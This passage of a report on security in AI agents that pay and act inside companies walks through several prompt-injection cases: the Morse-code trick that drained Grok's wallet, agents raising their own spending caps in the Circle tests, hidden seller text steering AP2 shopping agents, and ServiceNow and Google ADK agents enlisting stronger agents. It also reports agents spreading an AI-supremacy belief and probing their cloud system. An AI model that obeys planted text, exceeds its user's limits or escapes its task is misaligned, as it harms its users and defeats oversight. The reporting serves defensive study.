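Bankless reports that later the same day a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH of those fees. Bankr's co-founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, then announced that the bot would stop responding to Grok in order to protect its future fees. ForkLog instead attributes the decision to the creation of 17 tokens through Grok. Both could have played a part, but the co-founder's concern for the fees fits Bankless's account better. Bankless also links to Grok's post about the transfer, so this earlier exploit seems real, although the evidence is thinner than for the later one.

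### The theft of 4 May 2026

The most detailed account is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which describes four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token that widened what the wallet could do.
2. The attacker posted a message containing Morse code and got Grok to translate it.
3. Grok's public reply contained the translation, which tagged Bankrbot and told it to send the tokens.
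4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from Grok's account and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker.

The attacker moved the money to a second wallet and sold it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes. The Morse code post disappeared too, so CryptoSlate could not examine its exact wording. The transfer is on the public blockchain, and Bankr has confirmed that a prompt injection caused it.

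Grok did little that its developers would have trained it to refuse. Translating Morse code is a harmless request, and Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, notes that Grok's safety checks would have classed the coded message as harmless. The translation did damage only because another program was reading Grok's replies and could move money.

| Party | What it controlled | What it did |
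|---|---|---|
| The attacker | An ordinary X account | Asked for a translation |
| Grok | The text of replies from its own X account | Posted the order in plain English |
| Bankrbot | Transfers from wallets linked to X accounts | Carried out the order |
| Bankr's developers | The rules on whose posts Bankrbot obeys | Had dropped a rule against obeying Grok |

Bankr treats a post as an order from the account's owner, which is reasonable for people because normally only the owner can post. 0xDeployer applied the same logic to Grok, saying that whoever controls its X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr and xAI staff do not. But a model writes the account's replies, and any X user can prompt it, so in practice anyone who could get Grok to repeat a payment order could spend from its wallet.

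Bankrbot correctly identified the account that had posted the order but had no way to detect that a stranger had supplied the words, so Grok was another confused deputy.

### What the theft cost

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, TodayOnChain about $174,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* about $200,000. The OECD's entry gives a narrower range, $155,000 to $180,000, besides the one quoted earlier.

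The figures probably differ because they use different token prices. If three billion tokens were worth $174,000, each was worth less than six thousandths of a cent, and the price of such a token can change within minutes. Selling that many at once would also push the price down, so the attacker may have received less than any of these figures.

0xDeployer said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. If the 80% figure is right, the final loss was about $30,000 to $40,000.

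The DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's account. According to TodayOnChain, it said the offer to return the money came only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the recovery was a matter of luck, because it depended on the attacker being identifiable.

### Conflicting accounts of the wallet's permissions

Reports disagree about how the wallet gained the right to make such a large transfer. Giskard says the attacker first sent it a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique token that works like a membership card, and that this lifted the normal transfer limits. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* also describes a gift and adds that the wallet's transfer rights had previously been limited. CryptoSlate says the attacker identified the NFT in the wallet before the incident, and it regards the token as only part of the explanation.

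The two versions may be compatible, because the attacker could have sent the token earlier and returned to use it. More outlets report the gift, but their reports are not independent. John relies on a post by an X user, and the AI Incident Database lists Giskard's article as one of its two sources. The blockchain records who sent each token and when, so checking it should settle the question.

If a stranger could expand the permissions of an agent's wallet by sending it a gift, even an owner who had carefully reviewed those permissions would be wrong about them once the gift arrived.

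Bankr blames a missing safeguard. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected orders to another, but the developers left out this rule when they rewrote the bot. The rule was probably the block that followed the March 2025 exploit. If so, Bankr had already fixed this weakness and then reintroduced it by accident.

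Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok's account. It has also pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies posted on X. These controls help owners who know they have a wallet and look after it, but Bankr automatically creates one for every account that interacts with its service, so xAI may never have asked for one. The block on Grok requires nothing from the owner, but it covers only Grok, and other automated accounts on X could repeat a stranger's words in the same way.

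### Agents that raised their own spending caps

Users who give an agent a wallet can usually cap its spending. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale (2026) tested whether agents would respect a cap. They used wallets from Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. Circle requires the user's approval before it raises a cap. In the test, the agent could also read the user's email, as many personal agents can, so it had access to the channel Circle used for approvals.

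The researchers put 10 USDC of real money in the wallet and capped spending at 0.01 USDC a day. Their standing instructions told the agent to obey only the user and to treat emails as data. They ran ten models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Claude families through three experiments, with 20 runs per model in each experiment, for a total of 600 runs.

| Experiment | User's request | Attacker | Models that bypassed the cap at least once |
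|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | None | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | The same | An email encourages the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | Summarize the inbox | Emails posing as the user ask for 0.02 USDC | 5 of 10, which also paid the attacker |

PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported the study in November, but its headline doesn't fit its main figure, because nobody tricked the agents in the first experiment. The user asked for three payments that would together have broken the user's own cap, and nine of the models sometimes raised the cap. The right response was to pay one invoice and ask about the others, because people set a cap for the cases in which they don't trust the agent's judgement.

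The planted email in the second experiment backfired with some models. Breckenridge and colleagues explain that these models recognized the injection, and fewer models raised the cap than when there was no attack.

The figures count models rather than runs, so a model that raised the cap in one run of 20 counts the same as one that did so every time. A model that raises the cap 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. The study found that rates varied widely between models and did not follow their general ability, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest one to give a wallet.

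The third experiment is the most worrying for someone like Marta, who asked only for a summary of her mail. Five models obeyed a stranger, first removing the limit that would have stopped the payment. The simple loss formula assumed that the user sets the gate and the agent then passes or fails it, but here the agent could change the gate itself. The €500 limit on Marta's settings page would therefore work only if her assistant had no way to change it.

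Circle has since changed its documentation to warn against this configuration. Breckenridge and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if every message from the user to the payment service passes through a computer that the agent controls, no procedure can accept all of the user's genuine approvals and also reject all of the agent's forgeries. The service needs a trusted device that the agent can't reach and that can prove it created the cryptographic key behind each approval. Their prototype, Countersign, runs on ordinary phones. The proof makes the strong assumption that the agent has taken over the whole computer, but the agents in the experiments needed much less access.

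### The dispute over Coinbase's toolkit

A similar gap led to a disagreement between the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and an outside researcher. Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. Thirteen days later, a researcher who publishes as x402warden reported a vulnerability in AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for building agents with wallets.

x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that the researcher set up in the style of Coinbase's own starter guide and ran on a test network, where the currency has no value. The researcher told the agent to send 0.00005 ETH to an outside address, and it did so without asking anyone to confirm. The report says the same design also exposed other powerful actions, including giving outsiders nearly unlimited permission to spend the wallet's tokens and logging in to remote computers.

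Coinbase accepted the finding, paid a $2,000 bounty and rated it medium severity. x402warden thought the rating was too low, because the problem lay in the toolkit's design and reached beyond the wallet. According to the report, one of AgentKit's payment components carried a warning about skipping confirmation but the wallet functions did not, which suggests that Coinbase understood the risk in at least one place.

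x402warden doesn't give Coinbase's reasons for the rating, but there is a plausible case for it. The researcher typed the order directly to the agent, in the position of its user. An agent with a transfer tool is supposed to send money when its user says so. A stranger would have to get the same order in through an email or a web page, and the published test doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed it there.

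The researcher also has a good argument. Many developers start from a company's example code, and some will connect the resulting agent to a public chat or an inbox. Anyone can then message the agent, and nothing checks the model's decision before the transfer goes through. The test proves that this configuration had no such check. How serious that is depends mostly on how many developers added one before they let strangers message their agents, and neither side has published a figure for that.

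### Losses, tests and attempts

Reports on planted payments sometimes describe attempts as losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but Zscaler reports payments only in its own sandbox. The monitor's entry on Capsule Security makes the same kind of error.

| Case | Status | Amount |
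|---|---|---|
| PayPal order found by Forcepoint | Attempt, no reported payment | $5,000 requested |
| Fake licence found by Zscaler | Attempt, with payments only in a sandbox | $3 or about 0.0012 ETH requested |
| Grok's trading fees, March 2025 | Reported theft | About 4 ETH |
| Grok's DRB tokens, May 2026 | Confirmed theft | $150,000 to $200,000, mostly returned according to Bankr |
| Circle wallets | Test with the researchers' own money | 0.02 USDC requested |
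| AgentKit | Test on a network without real money | 0.00005 ETH |

An agent can also lose a large sum without a planted order. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, the Solana network's currency, worth about $320. The agent sent the stranger its entire holding of roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. Reports treated this as a mistake by the agent, not an injection. The loss was more than twice the highest estimate for the Grok theft.

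The paper proposes checking each payment against limits on amount and recipient that the agent's operator has registered in advance. This check needs only the payment details, so it could have flagged both transfers without anyone working out why the agent made them.

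## Signed purchases the buyer did not intend

Checking the amount and the payee offers little protection when the payee is a real shop and the customer has agreed to the price. A dishonest seller can get that agreement by influencing the customer's shopping agent. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have been building systems that record the customer's agreement as a digital signature. The signature remains valid even if text hidden by the seller determined what the customer bought.

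### How an agent pays with a signature

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases that agents make on someone's behalf, in September 2025. Ordinary online payment assumes that a person clicked "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 replaces the click with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user authorized an agent to buy or pay.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret, and anyone can use the other to check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the record since.

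Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested the original design of AP2, which had three mandates. The intent mandate recorded what the user wanted, the cart mandate fixed the items, price and shipping, and the payment mandate authorized the transfer. Google has since released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced plans to develop specifications for agent payments from AP2 and Mastercard's contribution, Verifiable Intent.

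AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, covering one specific cart. An open checkout mandate does roughly the job of the old intent mandate, and a closed one replaces the cart mandate.

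When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The user asks for a product, and the shopping agent talks to merchants and fills a cart.
2. The merchant signs the checkout, a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without any language model.
4. The trusted surface shows the user the details. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates with the user's key.
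5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a token, a stand-in for the card that works for this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its own cart and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks the payment mandate.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

A user who will be away signs open mandates beforehand. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The mandates can limit the purchase by product, merchant, price range, total budget and expiry time. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates with its own key, which the user endorsed in the open mandates.

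| Record | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout (items and price) | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates (the user's limits) | Nobody, as the purchase doesn't need them | User |
| Closed mandates (one specific cart) | User | Agent |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor |

AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign for the user with its own key after the user has approved, as long as the agent can't reach that key. This condition matters because some agents in the Circle wallet tests raised their own spending caps when they could reach the approval channel.

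Together, the signatures prove that the merchant offered these items at this price and that someone with the right key approved them. Each payment mandate includes a hash, a short code computed from the checkout. Changing any item in the cart would change the code, so a thief can't attach an approval to a different purchase. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a shopping standard that works with AP2, says the checkout mandate "protects business" and the payment mandate "protects funds". Neither mandate proves that the agent had good reasons for choosing the product.

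Two other protocols launched in late 2025, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from Stripe and OpenAI and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. According to Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera, in *Poisoned Mandates*, both protocols, like AP2, use signed mandates, restrict what a payment token can do and divide the work among separate roles. They also claim that none of the three treats a merchant's product description as text an attacker may control. They tested only AP2, so their claim about the other two is a judgement about design.

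### Where the seller's text gets in

Suppose Marta wants a sander that connects to her workshop's dust extractor. She asks her assistant, which uses AP2, to find one for under €200. One seller has hidden in his product description an instruction for AI agents to recommend his sander.

1. The assistant searches the catalogue, and the description enters the model's context along with the hidden sentence.
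2. The model puts this sander at the top of its list, although it has no connector for a dust extractor.
3. Marta chooses the top result, and the assistant adds it to the cart.
4. The merchant signs the checkout, which is accurate, since it does sell this sander for €180.
5. The trusted surface shows Marta the product's name and price, and she approves.
6. The payment companies check the signatures, the amount and the payee, and everything matches.

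The seller influenced the purchase in the second step, before anyone had signed. The model that read his description also built the cart, so Marta signed for a choice that his text produced. Approval was her last chance to notice that the connector was missing, but she could not have learned this from the name and price.

A planted instruction differs from a misleading advertisement because a shopper can read the advertisement and distrust it. Marta left the reading to her assistant, so she never saw the sentence that determined the purchase.

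### A hidden instruction in a shoe listing

Debi and colleagues built a small shop with four agents, which handled shopping, selling, payment processing and the management of customers' payment details. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the user asked for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes.

In ten trials with ordinary listings, the shop never put an irrelevant product first. The researchers then added a hidden instruction to one product's description, and that product came first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the buyer's constraints, such as a preferred brand. The request mentions no brand, so the preference presumably came from the shopping agent's follow-up questions. The other four were harder to judge because the product partly matched what the buyer wanted. In one trial, pieces of the hidden instruction appeared in the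 agent's answer, where an attentive buyer might have noticed them.

Ten successes in ten trials are strong evidence that the attack works on this shop, but ten trials are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would succeed ten times in a row about 3% of the time. The study also used one request and one model, with instructions the researchers wrote by hand.

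Debi and colleagues counted a success when the product ranked first, and they don't report how many purchases were completed. In their shop, a person still had to approve the intent, the cart and the payment, and might have rejected shoes of the wrong brand. A high ranking is more dangerous when the user is away, because the agent then chooses the product itself.

In another test, the attacker was a user of the shop who asked for other customers' data. The system exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. In a typical failure, it accepted the identity the user claimed and didn't check it again. Ordinary code that compared the claimed identity with the login would have prevented this, just as comparing two email addresses would have protected Instagram users.

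### Five attacks on AP2's sample shop

Bhorpe and colleagues, who work for the security company Repello AI, presented more serious results in a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2026. They planted text in one product description and ran it through AP2's reference implementation, the sample code that shows developers how the protocol works. Their abstract lists five outcomes:

- The agent presented the wrong product.
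- It overrode a user who had refused seven times.
- It carried the planted text through the whole chain of agents and past eight points at which a person was supposed to confirm, including a one-time password.
- It disparaged a competitor's product with invented reviews.
- One planted listing corrupted a separate, unrelated purchase that the user made later.

Bhorpe and colleagues say that every attack produced a valid, signed payment mandate for a transaction the user had never approved. Marta approved the wrong sander, but in these attacks the signature would be evidence of an approval that never took place.

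The abstract omits the number of trials and the model's name, so these outcomes show only what is possible. They may reflect a weakness in the sample code more than in the protocol. Version 0.2 of the protocol requires a trusted surface that no language model controls, and an agent should not be able to bypass it. If one did, the sample code probably let the agent handle steps that belonged to the user. According to AP2, the sample agents use simulated payment companies, so an attack on them would not move real money.

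A flaw in sample code can still do harm if developers copy it into real products. x402warden raised the same concern about Coinbase's toolkit. Agents would not necessarily behave better with real payments than with simulated ones.

### The hidden gift card

Google introduced UCP at a retail conference in January 2026. *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes how thieves might exploit it. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the team used language models to help write them.

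In one scenario, a criminal runs a website that lists discount codes. A shopping agent looks there for a coupon and reads hidden instructions to add a $100 gift card to the cart and send it to the criminal. The checkout screen shows only the total price, and the agent could explain the increase as tax or fees. The user approves, and the retailer delivers the gift card. In another scenario, hidden text on a product page makes a customer's agent claim a refund for an item that nobody returned.

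AP2's limits would stop the gift card if the user had signed an open mandate with a list of products. The merchant would then have to match each item in the cart to an entry on the list that allows it. Each entry has a set quantity, and the purchase passes only if every quantity is met and no item is left over. If Marta's list contained one pair of shoes in red or blue and one pair of socks, a cart with red shoes, socks and a gift card would fail because no entry allows the gift card.

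When the user is present, there may be no such list, so the protection depends on what the screen shows. AP2's sample confirmation screen lists each item with its quantity and price, so a user who read it would see the gift card. A developer who displayed only the total would recreate the weakness Unit 42 describes.

### The designers' reply

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" at present, and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. It also lists the risk that planted text will make a shopping agent choose malicious products or make poor purchases. This partly answers the criticism by Bhorpe and colleagues, because AP2's designers clearly expect sellers to mislead agents, though they have no rule for the product description itself.

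AP2 defends against this by limiting the damage. The merchant's signature guarantees that the offer is genuine, and the user's signed limits restrict how bad the outcome can be even if the model chooses poorly. The protection depends on how the user sets the limits, how often the agent can use them and whether the shop supports AP2.

The documentation's sample mandate allows one particular shoe from one merchant at no more than $200 and expires after an hour, so a hijacked agent could do little with it. But someone who asks for "good basketball shoes for outdoor use" hasn't chosen a product yet. The agent drafts the open mandate, and if it has already searched the shops, a seller's hidden text may have influenced its list of acceptable products. The user would then sign a mandate that allows the seller's shoe. AP2 allows a merchant to call the user back when a request is too vague, but a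 dishonest merchant has no reason to do so.

A hijacked agent might also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids this and recommends that ordinary code, which the model can't influence, check each closed mandate before signing it. Card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the rules don't require them to. If the agent's developer implements the check badly and nobody else performs it, the agent could spend several times the limit the user signed.

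AP2 also protects only the purchases that use it, and UCP turns on its AP2 extension only when both the shop and the shopping platform support it.

### Who bears the loss

Six banks warned about shopping agents in September 2026: ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), their report describes "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" when something goes wrong, and dispute procedures that leave out some of the companies involved. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that the banks are also concerned that agents may ask customers for card details and type them straight into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

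The banks want to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including a duty to disclose that an agent took part in a transaction and more openness about how agents make decisions. The banks have a commercial interest in keeping payments on their own networks, but companies that build the new systems also describe liability as unsettled. Visa's *Agentic commerce* lists liability among the parts of the payment infrastructure that still have to evolve.

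AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but leaves others to decide it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, notes that the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its records or how anyone would retrieve them. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

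A signed mandate could make it harder for a customer like Marta to dispute a purchase. The merchant receives the checkout mandate partly to use as evidence, and a card network can compare what she signed with what she now disputes. The sample checkout in the documentation contains the product's name, price and quantity and the shipping and return policies, but not the product description or anything the agent told the user. If real checkouts follow that model, the evidence would show that Marta approved the sander but would not reveal the hidden sentence. She might do better to rely on the signed return policy, which allows 30 days in the sample.

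Card issuers give her little else to rely on. Painter warns that banks treat an authorized agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility, and Kiplinger reports that American Express is currently the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Kiplinger also passes on Painter's advice to check the bank's terms on authorized agents and to give an agent a separate account with a small balance. Painter runs an identity company, so he has an interest in stressing the lack of protection, but limiting the balance is sensible under any bank's rules.

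The retailer can also lose money. In Unit 42's scenario, the customer disputes the gift card purchase and the retailer bears the chargeback (the reversal of a card payment), even though its own systems were not at fault. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk decision-makers at UK online retailers, also treats liability as an open question. It reports that far more merchants believe AI agents are already buying on their sites than feel they have the standards or guidance they need.

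The sums at stake are probably modest for now. A speaker quoted by Payments Dive said that people mainly use agent payments for repeat and low-value purchases, subscriptions and bills, mostly with large retailers, and expected this to continue for another 12 to 18 months. In research by PYMNTS, only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. Instructions hidden in a product description are less likely to affect repeat purchases, because the customer has already chosen the product.

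The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, addresses part of the problem. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and it would direct NIST to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. But the buyer of the shirt would need evidence connecting their instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service, and Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require this.

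## Using one company agent against another

Agents inside a company also delegate work to one another. An agent that can only read help-desk tickets may ask another agent to edit one, and a stranger who can write a ticket may be able to trigger that request. This is second-order injection, in which one agent reads planted text that makes it enlist another agent with more permissions.

Companies can try to protect themselves by giving few permissions to agents that read strangers' text, but this precaution can fail if those agents can delegate tasks to others with more permissions. The fullest account comes from Aaron Costello, who was chief of security research at AppOmni in November 2025. He attacked Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow's software for help desks and other office work.

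### How agents find each other

Now Assist agents can cooperate even if no developer has linked them in a workflow. When one agent can't finish a task, two background components bring in another agent. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks, and the Orchestrator searches for the agent best suited to each task. Gemini's orchestrator, which started the Home Agent in the boiler attack, did both jobs.

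Three settings decide which agents the Orchestrator can choose. When Costello tested them, all three allowed cooperation by default:

- **Model:** both of the language models that customers could select supported agent discovery, the ability to find and call other agents.
- **Team:** agents can call only their teammates, but all agents that an administrator deploys to the same chat channel join one team automatically.
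- **Discoverability:** ServiceNow marks every agent as discoverable when someone publishes it.

An administrator who publishes a ticket summarizer and later adds a record editor to the same chat therefore connects the two, perhaps without knowing it. Costello writes that most administrators don't realize the background components exist.

### The two tickets

Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarized help-desk tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He created a low-privileged user who could write tickets but not read anyone else's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

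The attack went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user creates a ticket with planted text in its description. The text tells any agent reading it to copy the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one before continuing, and to ask other agents for help if necessary.
2. The administrator gives the summarizing agent a task that involves reading the ticket.
3. The summarizing agent can't edit records, so the system enlists the Record Management agent.
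4. The Record Management agent reads the confidential ticket and copies its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user opens their own ticket and reads the confidential text.

By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the text they read:

| Step | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|
| Writing the planted text | The low-privileged user's |
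| Reading the planted text | The administrator's |
| Finding the stronger agent | Nobody's, because the team and discoverability settings decided |
| Reading the confidential ticket | The administrator's |
| Copying it into the attacker's ticket | The administrator's |
| Reading the copy | The low-privileged user's |

No access rule failed. The administrator was allowed to read and edit both tickets, and the attacker was allowed to read their own. The Record Management agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

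In other tests, more complex planted text made an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. On a system that could send email, Costello also got agents to send the contents of records to an outside address. As with Gemini, the worst case depends on all the tools the team of agents has. He does not report the number of attempts or the success rate, so his tests show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

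### A flaw or a setting

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello partly agrees, and told The Hacker News that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. They disagree about whether those defaults are safe. Costello called the discovery alarming and said that companies that don't examine their settings closely are "likely already at risk".

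ServiceNow's defaults are reasonable in some ways, because customers buy several agents partly so that the agents can help each other, the agents in the test did nothing the administrator couldn't have done by hand, and the administrator controls every setting involved. The argument against the defaults is that people can only change settings they know about, and automatic grouping gives them no reason to look. The built-in protection against injection didn't make up for this.

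The defaults alone may not be enough for an attack, though. Costello writes that these attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without asking for approval. He doesn't make clear whether the tools in the ticket test shipped that way. In his later research, the Record Management agent's tool for creating records did ask for confirmation.

AppOmni also sells a product, AgentGuard, that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of behaviour, and Costello says he built it because of this problem. His account is still useful because he names the agents and settings, so customers can check their own systems. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

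### What has changed at ServiceNow

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed a more serious ServiceNow vulnerability, which Costello called BodySnatcher and which involved no planted text. Some of the connections that let outside programs communicate with ServiceNow's agents used the same secret key for every customer. Anyone with that key could impersonate a user by supplying their email address. Costello posed as an administrator and told the Record Management agent to create a new account with full administrator rights.

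ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after Costello reported it. The company told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. It also removed the Record Management agent, the stronger agent in the two-ticket test, from the product, but customers can still build an equally powerful one.

ServiceNow now offers more ways to limit what an agent can do, which it explains in *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026. It distinguishes three controls:

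- **Access control lists** decide who may start an agent. They don't limit what the agent does afterwards, which ServiceNow describes as a common misunderstanding.
- **User identity** decides whose permissions the agent uses. By default, these are the permissions of whoever or whatever started it, which may be another agent. The alternative is an "AI user", an account with fixed roles.
- **Role filtering**, also called role masking, limits the roles an agent can take over from the person who started it.

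New customers' systems now refuse access to any agent without an explicit access list. Existing customers who upgrade have to opt in, so many systems that were running when Costello published his findings may still have the more permissive setting.

These controls reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but by default the agent still acts under the identity of the person who started the conversation. When an administrator asks about a ticket, the agent therefore has the administrator's permissions, except those that role masking removes.

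### The same problem on other platforms

The closest parallel is in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. Pillar Security found that one agent there sorted contributions from the public, while a second agent with more access was reserved for the project's maintainers. Mentioning @gemini-cli in a comment started the second agent. A Pillar Security researcher planted text in a contribution to make the sorting agent post such a comment.

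The model ignored the first attempts, apparently because its instructions told it to follow the project's contributor guidelines. The researcher then presented the comment as a step the guidelines required, and the agent posted it. Grok and Bankrbot failed in a similar way, since Bankrbot also accepted an order because of the account that posted it.

According to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), the flaws let attackers reach sensitive credentials and tamper with proposed code changes. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws. Cyber Security News reports that Google considered the scenario of malicious code entering the project ineligible for a reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the code. Google was relying on human review, just as ServiceNow relies on administrators to choose safe settings,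 but attackers could have used stolen credentials without anyone's approval.

A few days after the disclosure, Google added a new agent to the repository. The agent was supposed to run only safe commands, but one of its permitted programs, the version-control tool git, can run other programs. Anyone able to open an issue (a public report about a bug or request) could potentially have used this to steal the project's credentials. An agent with a short list of permitted tools can still have broad powers if one of those tools can start other programs.

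Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks on a sample application for Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. A supervisor agent divided requests among three others, which handled energy forecasts, solar panels and peak electricity use. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chatbot, so this was direct injection, but the attacks show how an attacker can reach other agents through their supervisor.

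The supervisor's instructions told it not to reveal its agents, but its answer to a question about their general abilities gave enough information to identify them. Unit 42 then told the supervisor to pass a message unchanged to the solar panel agent. That agent opened a fraudulent ticket for a refund, although its ticket tool was meant only for solar panel problems it couldn't solve.

Unit 42 ran these tests with Bedrock's protections switched off. When it switched on the built-in filter for prompt attacks, the filter stopped every attack, whereas ServiceNow's filter didn't stop Costello's ticket. The results aren't a fair comparison of the filters because the attacks were different. Unit 42's attacker typed into the chatbot, using indirect questions to draw out system details and then telling it to create a fraudulent ticket. Costello planted his text in a record, where it could pass for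 an odd instruction about how to handle a ticket.

Delegation can also cross company boundaries. ServiceNow lets customers connect its agents to systems on Google Cloud and Azure OpenAI through Agent2Agent, a shared protocol that agents use to find and call each other. The connection requires a login or a key. But each agent publishes a short description of its abilities, and Unit 42 warns that a malicious agent's description can contain planted instructions. The calling agent would read those instructions while still choosing which agent to call.

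### How far planted text spreads

Costello's attack needed only one agent to follow instructions in a stranger's text. The request that reached the second agent probably looked like an ordinary one from a teammate. Taking over a whole group of agents is harder, because each one has to pass the text on.

*Prompt Infection* (2024) tested this on groups of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two OpenAI models that are now old. It compared ordinary planted text with text that also told each agent to copy it into its messages. In attacks involving scams, malware and manipulated content, the self-copying text had a 13.92% higher success rate on GPT-4o and was about three times as effective (209% more) on GPT-3.5.

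The results for data theft were different. The self-copying text did better with three agents, but the ordinary text did better by an average of 8.48% as the groups grew. According to the paper, this was because copying the text gave every agent an additional job, and so another chance to fail.

The self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only the messages sent to it than when all the agents shared one message history. With separate messages, a single agent that refuses breaks the chain. If each agent independently passes the text on with probability *p*, the text gets through *n* agents in a row with probability *pⁿ*. At 80% per agent, it gets through three agents 51% of the time and six agents 26% of the time.

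In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. Six agents worked together on a coding project, and the researchers instructed one of them, which could only send messages, to spread a belief to the others. The beliefs ranged from concern for whales to the idea that AI systems should dominate humans. To find wording that spread well, the researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and kept the versions that worked best.

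An agent counted as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. By that measure, the AI supremacy belief spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, the agents abandoned their coding task and began probing the cloud system they were running on. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did equally well.

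Harmful beliefs generally spread less than harmless ones. Few agents became infected when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. An agent became almost immune when its instructions included a short warning about such messages.

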